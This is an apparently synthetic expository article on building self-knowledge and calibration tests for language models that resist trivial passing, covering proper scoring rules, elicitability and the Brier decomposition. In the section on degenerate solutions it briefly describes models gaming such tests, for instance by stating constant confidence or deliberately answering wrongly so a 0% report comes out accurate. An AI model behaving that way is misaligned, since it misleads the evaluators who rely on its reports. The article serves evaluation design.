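# Designing introspection and calibration tests for language models that cannot be passed trivially

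## What does it mean to pass a self-knowledge test trivially?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. In a self-knowledge test, the model answers questions about itself, such as how sure it is of an answer, what it would do in some situation, or what is going on inside it while it writes, and the testers check its replies against the facts. Accurate replies are useful to developers and users. If a model's stated confidence is reliable, a system that uses the model can pass doubtful questions to a stronger model or a human reviewer. Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet after release, so trustworthy forecasts of its own behavior would fill some of the gaps.

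A model passes a self-knowledge test trivially when it uses a degenerate solution, a way of answering that earns a top or near-top score without the self-knowledge the test is meant to measure. Whether a test has a degenerate solution depends on its questions, how replies are scored, and what has pushed the model towards certain ways of answering.

### Three kinds of test

In a test of stated confidence, the model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 on each. One question asks for the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. If a model replies with option C and a confidence of 30, the answer key shows whether C is right, and the 30 tests the model's self-knowledge.

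A self-prediction test asks a model to predict its own output on a prompt it has not yet answered. In one example, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asks a model what the second character of its continuation would be if it were given the unfinished sentence "Early in 1931, the". The model answers "i". Given only the unfinished sentence in a separate conversation, it continues with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the prediction was correct. Binder and colleagues ask for a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could pass trivially by ignoring the hypothetical framing and completing the sentence. Other tests ask for rates. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asks, among other things, how often a model would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, and compares the reply with how often it does.

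The last kind of test concerns internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told models that a researcher might plant a "thought" in their processing and asked whether they detected one. On some trials he used concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute and pass on). When he injected the vector for "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected an injected thought and named constellations. With no injection, it replied that it detected nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, and the production models he tested raised no false alarms in 100 control trials.

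An evaluator needs only an answer key to check stated confidence. Checking a self-prediction requires running the model a second time, and it may not behave as it did when it made the prediction. Internal states have no answer key, so Lindsey had to create the state he then asked the model about.

### The basic measures

Most scores for stated confidence need only a stated probability and a verdict of right or wrong for each question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definitions of calibration, the Brier score, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. Sharpness and resolution come from the study of weather forecasts.

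| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies | Of 20 answers with 70% confidence, 14 are right |
| Sharpness | How far stated probabilities spread away from the average towards 0 and 1 | Reports of 5% and 95% are sharper than reports of 45% and 55%, whatever the outcomes |
| Resolution | How much the actual success rate differs between groups of cases with different reports | Answers at 80% confidence are right 85% of the time and answers at 40% only 35% of the time; if both groups were right 60% of the time, resolution would be zero |
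| Brier score | Squared difference between stated probability and outcome (1 or 0), averaged over cases; lower is better | A report of 80% costs 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong |
| ECE | Average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, after grouping cases by confidence | Half the answers carry 90% confidence and 80% of them are right; half carry 60% and 60% of them are right; the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so ECE is 0.05 |
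| AUROC | Chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, ties counting half | Right answers at 90% and 60%, wrong ones at 70% and 30%: the right answer is higher in three of four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75 |

Sharpness is a property of the reports alone, so a model can be sharp while knowing little. On *ConfidenceBench*, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence reports were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, yet it had the worst Brier score of the 15 models, 0.367. AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. If a calibrated model raised every confidence by ten points, its AUROC would stay the same but it would no longer be calibrated. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, using terms from psychology. Calibration is how well confidence matches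 accuracy, and sensitivity is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

The Brier score responds to both, and also to how often the model is right in the first place, so a single Brier figure is hard to read without the accuracy beside it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare their models with a guesser who picks one of four options at random and always states 25%. The guesser's expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. But the most accurate model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Had it stated 100% every time, its Brier score would have equalled its error rate, 0.173, and it would have beaten the baseline with reports that carried no information at all. (Its actual score was 0.103.)

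### Where degenerate solutions come from

Sometimes a test can be passed trivially because of how it is scored. An empty report, meaning one that the model could give without looking at the particular question, gets the best possible score or close to it.

ECE has this weakness, since a model can push it towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. Self-prediction tests have a similar problem. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, it can predict its own behaviour correctly in 80% of cases by always answering "even". Binder and colleagues therefore count a model as failing unless it does better than always giving the most common answer. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a set of five confidence and self-assessment tasks, adds two penalties to the Brier score, one for flat reports and one for a narrow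 range, because a model that states about 100% on every item otherwise earns a moderate score. The paper concedes that it is debatable whether these penalties are fair to a model with uniformly high confidence. Blandfort and Pawar instead correlate predicted with measured rates across situations and score a constant prediction as zero. Llama-3.3-70B made such a prediction when asked how often it would cave in to pushback, answering 0% for every subject.

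Even with a sound score, a model can pass a self-knowledge test trivially if the answer is available from public cues. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly reports that the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 would be 6, which any system that can multiply would also report. Confidence tests can have the same problem. One *ConfidenceBench* question asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, and a reader can see from the question alone that 25% is a sensible confidence to state. The models tended to state 25% on such questions even where they guessed right far more often, which suggests that they were judging the type of question rather than their own chances of being right.

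Blandfort and Pawar measured how well public knowledge predicts a model's behaviour. Across nine behavioural evaluations, models that were shown the exact test items made predictions about themselves that correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 for the averaged answers of other models about themselves. Without these comparisons, the 0.24 might have passed for modest self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar outcome for judgments about language, where similarity between models largely explained an apparent advantage of self-report. In such cases, a claim of self-knowledge needs evidence of privileged access, which means that the model has information about itself that an equally capable outside observer lacks.

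A model can also base reports of its internal states on public cues. It may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design of language models, because its training data included that description. It may also work out what it is thinking about by rereading what it has just written, as any other reader could. Lindsey rules out both cases by requiring that the report depend causally on the internal state and that this influence not run through the model's own output.

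Finally, a model can pass by changing its behaviour to fit its report. For example, a model that deliberately answers a question wrongly can accurately state 0% confidence in its answer. Training can have the same effect without any intention by the model. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that trains models to make their behaviour and their explanations of it agree. When the training changed the behaviour, a predictor that never saw the explanations also improved, from 73.0% to 78.5% accuracy. When it changed only the explanations, that predictor's accuracy stayed at 73.2%. Part of the improved agreement therefore came from behaviour that had become easier to predict even without the explanations. Training can also make a model's reports less accurate. Blandfort and Pawar found that finetuning a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the tuned model's reports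 partly described how it had behaved before finetuning.

### What an incentive is for a language model

Writers on scoring say that a score "rewards" a certain report, which is literally true for a human forecaster paid a bonus based on the score. For language models, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) caution in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that any specific assumption about what the model values is hard to justify and that credible incentives are difficult to create. Incentives can still affect a model through training, selection or the prompt.

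The most direct way to pass a self-knowledge test trivially is to train on it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a model either answers a factual question or replies "IDK". For a threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p can expect p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ from answering, which simplifies to p − τ, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above τ. If this score is also the training reward, training strengthens whatever internal patterns led to well-scored replies. The model doesn't have to want points for this to happen. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly treats "motivation" as a description of input and output that helps to predict what a model does, without claiming that a matching mechanism exists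 inside. The strengthened pattern doesn't have to involve self-knowledge either. For example, a model might score well enough by abstaining on every question about an obscure person.

Choosing models by their test scores can favor guessing even if nobody trains on the scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that admits uncertainty with an otherwise similar one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher when a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, so a developer who uses a benchmark graded this way to decide which version to release will choose the guesser. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper used right-or-wrong grading.

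On present evidence, the prompt is the weakest channel. Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators state in the question that the model should answer only if its confidence is above t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes prompts that give only the points, so the model has to derive the threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points and found almost no change in confidence or abstention. On a very hard benchmark, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. Answering at those penalties raises the expected score only when confidence is above about 91%, but the model's decisions matched the best policy for its own stated confidence only about a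 quarter of the time.

Yamin and colleagues told models estimating the probability of a diagnosis that they would be scored by squared error. The estimates from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed no more than they did between repeated runs, while those from Llama-4 Scout changed considerably more. The lack of change is hard to interpret, because honest reporting is the best response to a squared-error score, and a model that was already honest had no reason to change its estimates. A change would also be ambiguous. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) notes that stating a reward for declining to answer also draws attention to the option of declining, so a change could reflect the reward, the added attention, or both.

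A degenerate solution can matter even when a model has no incentive to adopt it. If a model is tested once, after training has finished, and the prompt doesn't mention the score, the score cannot have shaped its replies. But the model may habitually state the same confidence everywhere for some unrelated reason, and if the scoring method favours such reports, the model will still appear to have self-knowledge.

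### Ten questions

We can compare scores by hand using a model that answers ten questions. It has a 0.9 probability of answering each of the five easy questions correctly and a 0.3 probability for each of the five hard ones. On average, it gets 4.5 easy questions and 1.5 hard ones right, for an accuracy of 0.6.

The relevant self-knowledge is whether the model can tell if each question is easy or hard. If it can, it will honestly report 90% confidence on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones. If it knows only its overall accuracy, its best honest report is 60% for every question. A model that can tell the questions apart might also report less extreme numbers than it believes, such as 80% and 40%.

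## Which beliefs can a score make a model report truthfully?

The model in the ten-question example believes it has a 90% chance of being right on each easy question and a 30% chance on each hard one. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and the observed outcome into a score, and it determines whether the model does best by reporting those numbers or by reporting 80% and 40%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, a false report can have the same expected score as the honest one.

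### Strictly proper scores

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line of algebra. Suppose a model believes that its answer is right with probability p and reports r. It pays (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong, so its expected cost is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The model cannot change p(1 − p) by reporting differently. The other term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting its true belief. In the ten-question example, honest reports receive an average penalty of 0.09 on easy questions and 0.21 on hard ones, or 0.15 overall. Reporting 80% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones raises the overall average to 0.16, as does exaggerating to 100% and 20%. Reporting 60% every time raises it to 0.24.

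A small change to the formula can remove this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between report and outcome, the expected penalty is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. This is linear in r, so the best report is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it. The ten-question model would receive an average penalty of 0.30 for reporting honestly, but only 0.20 for reporting 100% on the easy questions and 0% on the hard ones. Gneiting and Raftery note that an equivalent rule, the linear score, isn't proper "despite its intuitive appeal". Its score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

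The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It gives one point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs. A model that believes an outcome is 70% likely cannot gain by lying, but it scores just as well by reporting 51% or 99%.

Adjusting a strictly proper score can also make it improper. An evaluator can safely add any amount that depends only on the outcome. But the Metacognitive Probe adds penalties for flat and narrow reports to the Brier score, and these depend on the reports themselves. A model whose actual confidence is 60% on every question can reduce the penalties by varying its reports, and the reduction may exceed the added squared error. Forecasters often rescale their average score against a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the original score is proper. For skill scores based on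 the Brier score, at least, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Some scoring rules reward honesty for a geometric reason. For a fixed report r, the expected score is p times the score for a right answer plus (1 − p) times the score for a wrong one, where p is the model's belief that its answer is right. Plotted against p, this is a straight line, and each possible report has its own line. If higher scores are better, honesty is best when, at every belief p, the line for the report p is at least as high as all the others. The highest points then form a curve G(p), which gives an honest reporter's expected score. This curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, because it is the maximum of straight lines. If it has no straight stretches, each line touches it at a single point and the rule is strictly proper.

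The construction also works in reverse. Any strictly convex curve G, with slope G′, gives a strictly proper rule that scores a right answer as G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and a wrong one as G(r) − rG′(r). For example, G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives scores of −(1 − r)² and −r², which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that McCarthy described this link in 1956 for finitely many outcomes, and that Gneiting and Raftery later extended it to outcomes of any kind. Most writers cite Savage's 1971 version.

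Another convex curve gives the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The true belief is the best report under every strictly proper score, but which of two wrong reports is better can depend on the score, as Hu and Kash (2025) stress in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*. If the true belief is 90%, then under the Brier score, reporting 80% does 0.010 worse than reporting the truth and reporting 99% does 0.008 worse, so the exaggeration is slightly better. Under the logarithmic score, the differences are 0.037 and 0.144, so the cautious report is clearly better. Since no real model states perfect probabilities, the choice between proper scores can change which model ranks first.

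### Elicitable properties

An evaluator may want a model to report something other than the probability that an answer is right, such as the answer's length or how much the answer would vary if the model tried again. Each of these is a property of a probability distribution, meaning a summary that can be computed from the full distribution. A property is elicitable if some scoring rule makes its true value the unique best report. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) traces the idea to Osband in 1985 and the term "elicitable" to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008.

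Suppose that a model, when asked for an essay, writes 100 words with probability 0.6 and 600 words with probability 0.4. If the evaluator scores the model's forecast of the length by squared error, the best report is the mean, 300 words, even though the model never writes an essay of that length. Under absolute error, the best report is the median, 100 words. To elicit any other quantile, the evaluator needs a score that penalizes overestimates and underestimates at different rates.

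| Property | Question to the model | Score that makes the true value the best report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | How long are your essays on average? | Squared error |
| Median | What length do you exceed half the time? | Absolute error |
| 90th percentile | What length do you exceed one time in ten? | Absolute error, with underestimates costing nine times as much as overestimates |
| Probability of an event | How likely are you to write over 500 words? | Brier score |

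The probability of an event is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so squared error works for probabilities as well as for other means.

If a question asks for one property and the score rewards another, a reporter who knows nothing can outscore one who has all the relevant knowledge. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* demonstrates this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the true mean for each day and reported it, while another reported 0.05 every day. Under squared error, the informed forecaster did better, with an average error of 5.07 against 7.61. Under absolute error, the constant report did slightly better, with 0.96 against 0.97, because the median price was less than half the mean. A third forecaster, who had the same knowledge as the informed one but tailored each report to absolute error,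 scored 0.86. The paper recommends that evaluators either announce the score in advance or name an elicitable property and use a score that fits it.

### The mixture condition

Some properties have no suitable score. Osband found a condition about mixtures that a property must meet to have one, and many properties fail it. To draw from a mixture of two distributions, one tosses a (possibly weighted) coin to choose a distribution, then draws from it.

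Suppose a scoring rule elicits some property, and two distributions P and Q both have the value v for that property. Then reporting v has a lower expected loss than any other report under both P and Q. If we draw from P with probability λ and from Q with probability 1 − λ, the expected loss of any report is λ times its expected loss under P plus (1 − λ) times its expected loss under Q. So v also has a lower expected loss than any other report under the mixture. Since the rule elicits the property, v must be the mixture's true value.

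If two distributions share a value of an elicitable property, then every mixture of them must share it too (*The Scope of Multicalibration*, 2023). The mean meets this condition, since mixing two distributions that both average 300 words gives another with the same average. The probability of an event meets it for the same reason. The median and other quantiles also meet it, since if half of each distribution lies below 100 words, then so does half of any mixture.

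A score based on a single answer cannot make a model truthfully report the variance of its own answers, because one answer doesn't show whether another attempt would have gone differently. A model that always writes 100 words has zero variance in length, as does one that always writes 600, but a model that writes each length half the time has a variance of 62,500. Any score that made zero the unique best report for both consistent models would also make it the best report for the inconsistent one. The same problem applies to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are. When a model continues a number sequence with an even or odd number, always choosing even gives zero entropy, as does always choosing odd, but choosing each half the time gives one bit.

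A score also cannot elicit the probability of a model's most likely answer if the model reports only that probability. Suppose one model answers "even" with probability 0.7 and "odd" with probability 0.3, while another does the reverse. Both should report 0.7. Any score that makes 0.7 the best report for both models also makes it the best report for an equal mixture of them, but the mixture gives each answer half the time, so its correct report is 0.5. The question "How likely are you to answer 'even'?" does have a strictly proper score, because it names an event.

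### Asking for two things together

These properties become elicitable if the model also reports something else. The variance equals the mean of the squared lengths minus the square of the mean length. Both means are elicitable, so an evaluator can ask for both, score each by squared error, and calculate the variance. The essay-writing model with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 should report a mean of 300 and a mean square of 150,000, which gives a variance of 150,000 − 90,000 = 60,000. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024) cover this approach, called indirect elicitation, in a survey of the field.

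The evaluator can also ask directly for the property of interest together with a companion. For the most likely answer, the model names an answer and states the probability r that it will give it. The evaluator then runs the model and pays 2r − r² if the named answer appears and −r² if it doesn't. If the named answer has true probability q, the expected payment is 2rq − r², which is highest at r = q. Honesty about the probability is therefore best whichever answer the model names, and it earns q² on average. Since q² is larger for likelier answers, the model should name its most likely one. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it can expect 0.49 for naming the likelier answer and 0.09 for the other. (A later section applies rewards of this type to answers that can be right or wrong.)

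The mixture condition no longer applies to the pair because the two models don't share a value. One should report "even" with 0.7 and the other "odd" with 0.7. Similarly, the model that always writes 100 words and the one that always writes 600 have the same variance but different means.

Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, proved a general result behind these examples. If a score elicits some report, an evaluator can elicit the best achievable expected score together with the report that achieves it. The variance is the lowest achievable expected squared error, and reporting the mean achieves it. One minus the probability of the top answer is the lowest achievable expected error rate, and naming the top answer achieves it. Financial regulators care about expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. No score elicits expected shortfall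 alone, but an evaluator can elicit it together with the quantile that marks where the worst cases begin, building on the theory of joint reports in Fissler and Ziegel (2015), *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*.

For entropy, this repair requires the model to report its whole distribution. Entropy is the lowest achievable expected loss under the logarithmic score, and only reporting that distribution achieves it. Frongillo and Kash showed that, under a mild technical restriction on the score, no shorter report is enough. With n possible answers, the model must state n − 1 probabilities, which is reasonable for a four-option question but not for an essay.

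### Scoring against two samples

An evaluator can also keep the single number and collect more data. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, studied scores that compare one report with several independent outcomes. If y₁ and y₂ are the lengths of two independently written essays, half their squared difference has an expected value equal to the variance. The evaluator can therefore score a reported variance r by

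(r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

This is squared error applied to a new quantity, so the best report is that quantity's mean. In the essay example, the two lengths differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. When they differ, half the squared difference is 125,000, so the mean is 0.48 × 125,000 = 60,000, which is the correct variance.

For answers that aren't numbers, the evaluator can ask the model how likely two of its independent answers are to match. The score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. A model that gives two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 should report 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always gives the same answer should report 1, and one that gives each of two answers half the time should report 0.5. The negative logarithm of the matching probability is the Rényi entropy of order 2. Frongillo and Kash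 note that eliciting the matching probability from a single outcome would require the model to report as many numbers as it would for the whole distribution.

The mixture argument no longer applies because the evaluator now observes pairs of answers. Suppose someone tosses a coin once to choose between a model that always says "even" and one that always says "odd", then runs the chosen model twice. The two answers always match. If a single model instead makes a fresh random choice on each run, its answers match only half the time. The evaluator couldn't distinguish these cases from one answer. Even for a rough question, such as whether a model's answers have high or low variance, the evaluator needs the second answer if the model replies only "high" or "low".

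More demanding questions need more samples. To elicit the chance that k answers all agree, an evaluator needs k samples when there are at least three possible answers. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues give examples of properties that no finite number of samples can elicit with a single reported number. An evaluator can usually rerun a language model easily, but the runs must be independent, so the model should start each one from the same prompt without seeing its earlier answers. An evaluator cannot resample a historical fact, which limits what a score can elicit about a model's uncertainty over its own confidence. A later section discusses this limit.

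### The most likely answer

If there are finitely many possible answers, the most likely one (the mode) is elicitable. The evaluator gives one point if the named answer occurs and zero otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected score by naming the answer it considers most likely. The self-prediction tests of Binder and colleagues use this kind of score to check whether a predicted character matches the actual one. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) note in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that this is essentially the only strict score for the mode of a finite set. The score gives the model no incentive to report how likely the named answer is.

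The mode of a continuous quantity, such as the exact time a model takes to reply, meets the mixture condition but isn't elicitable, so the condition is necessary for elicitability but not sufficient. Heinrich showed this in 2014 using distributions with a very high, narrow peak. The peak can contain so little probability that no amount of sampling is certain to find it.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler proved that no score can elicit the mode, even when the forecaster's distribution is known to have a single smooth peak. They take two sequences of single-peaked distributions, with peaks at different points, that both flatten out towards the same uniform distribution. A score that elicits the mode must give the first point a better expected score than the second throughout the first sequence, and a worse one throughout the second. In the limit, the two points must have equal expected scores.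 Repeating this argument over every interval shows that the score is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so it cannot reward reporting the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, found that asking for a limited set of other properties and calculating the mode from them doesn't work either.

An evaluator can ask the model for the interval of a fixed width that is most likely to contain the outcome, and give it a point if the outcome falls inside. With long free-text answers, the number of possible texts of a given length is finite, but a model may almost never write the same one twice, so a forecast of its exact wording would nearly always score zero. The evaluator can make the score usable by first sorting the texts into a few categories.

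### Premises, and what risk aversion changes

All these results assume that the evaluator observes the outcome. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by letting payment depend on a report and on trusted data from an independent source. If the answer key contains errors, the model's best confidence report is the probability that the key will mark its answer right, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. The results also assume that the report doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption fails if the model can change its later behaviour to fit its forecast, a problem discussed in a later section.

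Finally, the reporter must maximise its expected score. For a language model, this is an assumption about training or selection, and it becomes more relevant as developers optimise models against their evaluations. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested scores for written text with such optimisation in mind. Using a language model as the judge gave the closest agreement with human ratings, but rewriting a text to exploit the judge could raise its score without adding information. A score that agrees well with human ratings can therefore still be a bad target for optimisation. Even if the score has not influenced a model, a strictly proper rule guarantees that no misreport would have a better expected score than the model's true belief.

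A risk-averse person may prefer a smaller, safer payment to one with a higher expected value. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. The payment is 100 times one minus the squared error. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst will report 0.5 instead of their true belief to secure the certain 75.

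Milder risk aversion leads to hedging. If the analyst values each payment at its square root, the honest report is worth 8.92 on average, while a report of 0.7 is worth 8.94. Earlier work that Liu and Saona cite found more generally that risk-averse reporters move their probabilities towards an even split.

If the evaluator knows how the reporter values money, they can adjust the payments to cancel the effect. For the square-root analyst, they can pay the square of a strictly proper score that is never negative. Liu and Saona characterise all the proper rules for one standard family of risk-averse preferences. If the evaluator doesn't know the reporter's attitude to risk, they can use the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Because there are only two possible results, a reporter who prefers winning wants the highest chance of it, however risk-averse they are.

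Without such a lottery, a score can reveal much less. Liu and Saona examined rules for two outcomes that are proper at every level of risk aversion in that family. Apart from some extra freedom when the reporter claims certainty, the rules that respond to the report give a fixed higher score if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower score otherwise. They reveal which outcome the reporter thinks is more likely, but not by how much.

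The same arithmetic applies to a language model if its developer transforms a score before using it as a training reward. Training that maximises average reward is risk-neutral in that reward, so if the developer uses a strictly proper score unchanged, the model maximises its average reward by reporting its true belief. But if the reward is the square root of one minus the squared error, a model with a true belief of 75% does so by reporting about 70%.

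## Can a model be well calibrated and know nothing?

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell which questions it is more likely to get right, and in some kinds of test it doesn't even need to know how accurate it is overall. Yet evaluators often judge a model's stated confidence by its calibration alone.

### Scoring the ten questions

The table compares three ways of reporting in the ten-question example, assuming that the model's success rates equal their long-run values of 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. (In a single test of ten questions, chance would give even honest reports some calibration error, a complication for the next section.)

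| Report on easy and hard questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% and 50% | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.81 |

Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of each. If the model reports 100% confidence on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, it is overconfident by 10 and 20 points, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15. A user could still tell from these reports which answers to trust. If the model reported 60% on every question, the user couldn't tell, yet the ECE would be zero, the same as for honest reports of 90% and 30%. The overconfident reports get a better Brier score than the constant 60%.

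AUROC is the same for the honest and the overconfident reports because both rank the easy questions above the hard ones. On average, the model gets six answers right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 15.75 of these pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question. Another 7.5 pairs are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (15.75 + 3.75)/24, or 0.81.

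The logarithmic score is a proper score that ranks the overconfident reports below the empty ones. It imposes an infinite penalty when the model reports 100% and is wrong, which happens on one easy question in ten. If the model reported 99% instead, its average penalty would be 0.58, lower than the 0.67 for reporting 60% every time.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can distinguish these reports because it measures two things. Suppose a model gives the same report r to a group of questions and answers a fraction s of them correctly. The average penalty in the group is then (r − s)² + s(1 − s), by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be strictly proper. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, call the average of the first term over all groups the calibration score and the average of the second term the refinement score. They trace this split to Sanders (1963) and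 Murphy (1972).

The version that usually carries the name of Murphy, a meteorologist, has three terms. Let a be the model's overall accuracy. The variance of the outcomes over the whole test is a(1 − a), and it equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between groups:

a(1 − a) = average of s(1 − s) + average of (s − a)²

Solving for the average of s(1 − s) and substituting it into the Brier score gives

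Brier score = average of (r − s)² − average of (s − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is resolution, which lowers the score, and the last depends only on how often the model is right. In the example, the success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 each differ from the overall accuracy of 0.6 by 0.3, so separating the two kinds of question gives a resolution of 0.3², or 0.09.

| Report | Calibration term | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
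|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% and 50% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 |

The base-rate term is also the Brier score a model would get by giving its exact overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, so it is a better baseline than a random guesser. On *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would have scored 0.143 this way. It actually scored 0.103, so its reports contained some information about individual questions.

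Resolution depends on how the model sorts questions into groups, not on the probability it states for each group. Anyone with the test results can replace 100% with 90% and 50% with 30%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.175 to 0.15. Relabelling cannot improve the reports of 60%. Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can make nearly the same correction as results come in, by replacing each stated probability with the success rate so far among cases that received it. In the long run, this removes the penalty for miscalibration whatever the outcomes are. A simple program that tracks a model's record can therefore calibrate its reports, but it cannot improve how the model sorts the questions. Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score rather than with calibration alone.

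*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) extends the two-part split to every proper score. If a forecaster's calibration error vanishes under squared error, it also vanishes under every bounded proper score. But which forecaster has better refinement can depend on the score. In one example from the paper, two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and the one that does at least as well under squared error does worse under another proper score. This cannot happen when one forecaster's groups subdivide the other's, as when one model separates easy from hard questions and the other lumps them together.

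### Sharpness subject to calibration

Weather forecasters have long faced the problem of forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, meaning that among calibrated forecasters, the best is the one whose forecasts are most concentrated.

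They illustrated the need for this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each day's outcome, such as a temperature, came from a bell curve with variance 1 around a centre that varied from day to day. An ideal forecaster knew each day's centre. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution, so it issued the same forecast every day, with variance 2. A third forecaster, based on an example by Hamill, picked one of three wrong forecasts at random each day.

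The usual check of such forecasts takes the probability each forecast gave to values no higher than the one observed. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. All three forecasters passed, and the probabilities for Hamill's forecaster departed from an even spread by at most 0.0032. The forecasters differed in sharpness, with an average forecast variance of 1 for the ideal forecaster, 1.23 for Hamill's and 2 for the climatological one.

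When answers are either right or wrong, calibration links sharpness to knowledge. Each calibrated report equals the success rate of its group, so the reports vary exactly as much as the success rates do. Sharpness, measured as variance, therefore equals resolution, which is 0.09 for the honest model in the example.

The principle doesn't cover forecasters who aren't calibrated. It doesn't rank reports of 100% and 50%, which are miscalibrated, against constant reports of 60%, which are calibrated but have no sharpness. An evaluator who would accept somewhat worse calibration for more information needs a way to weigh the two against each other, and a proper score provides one.

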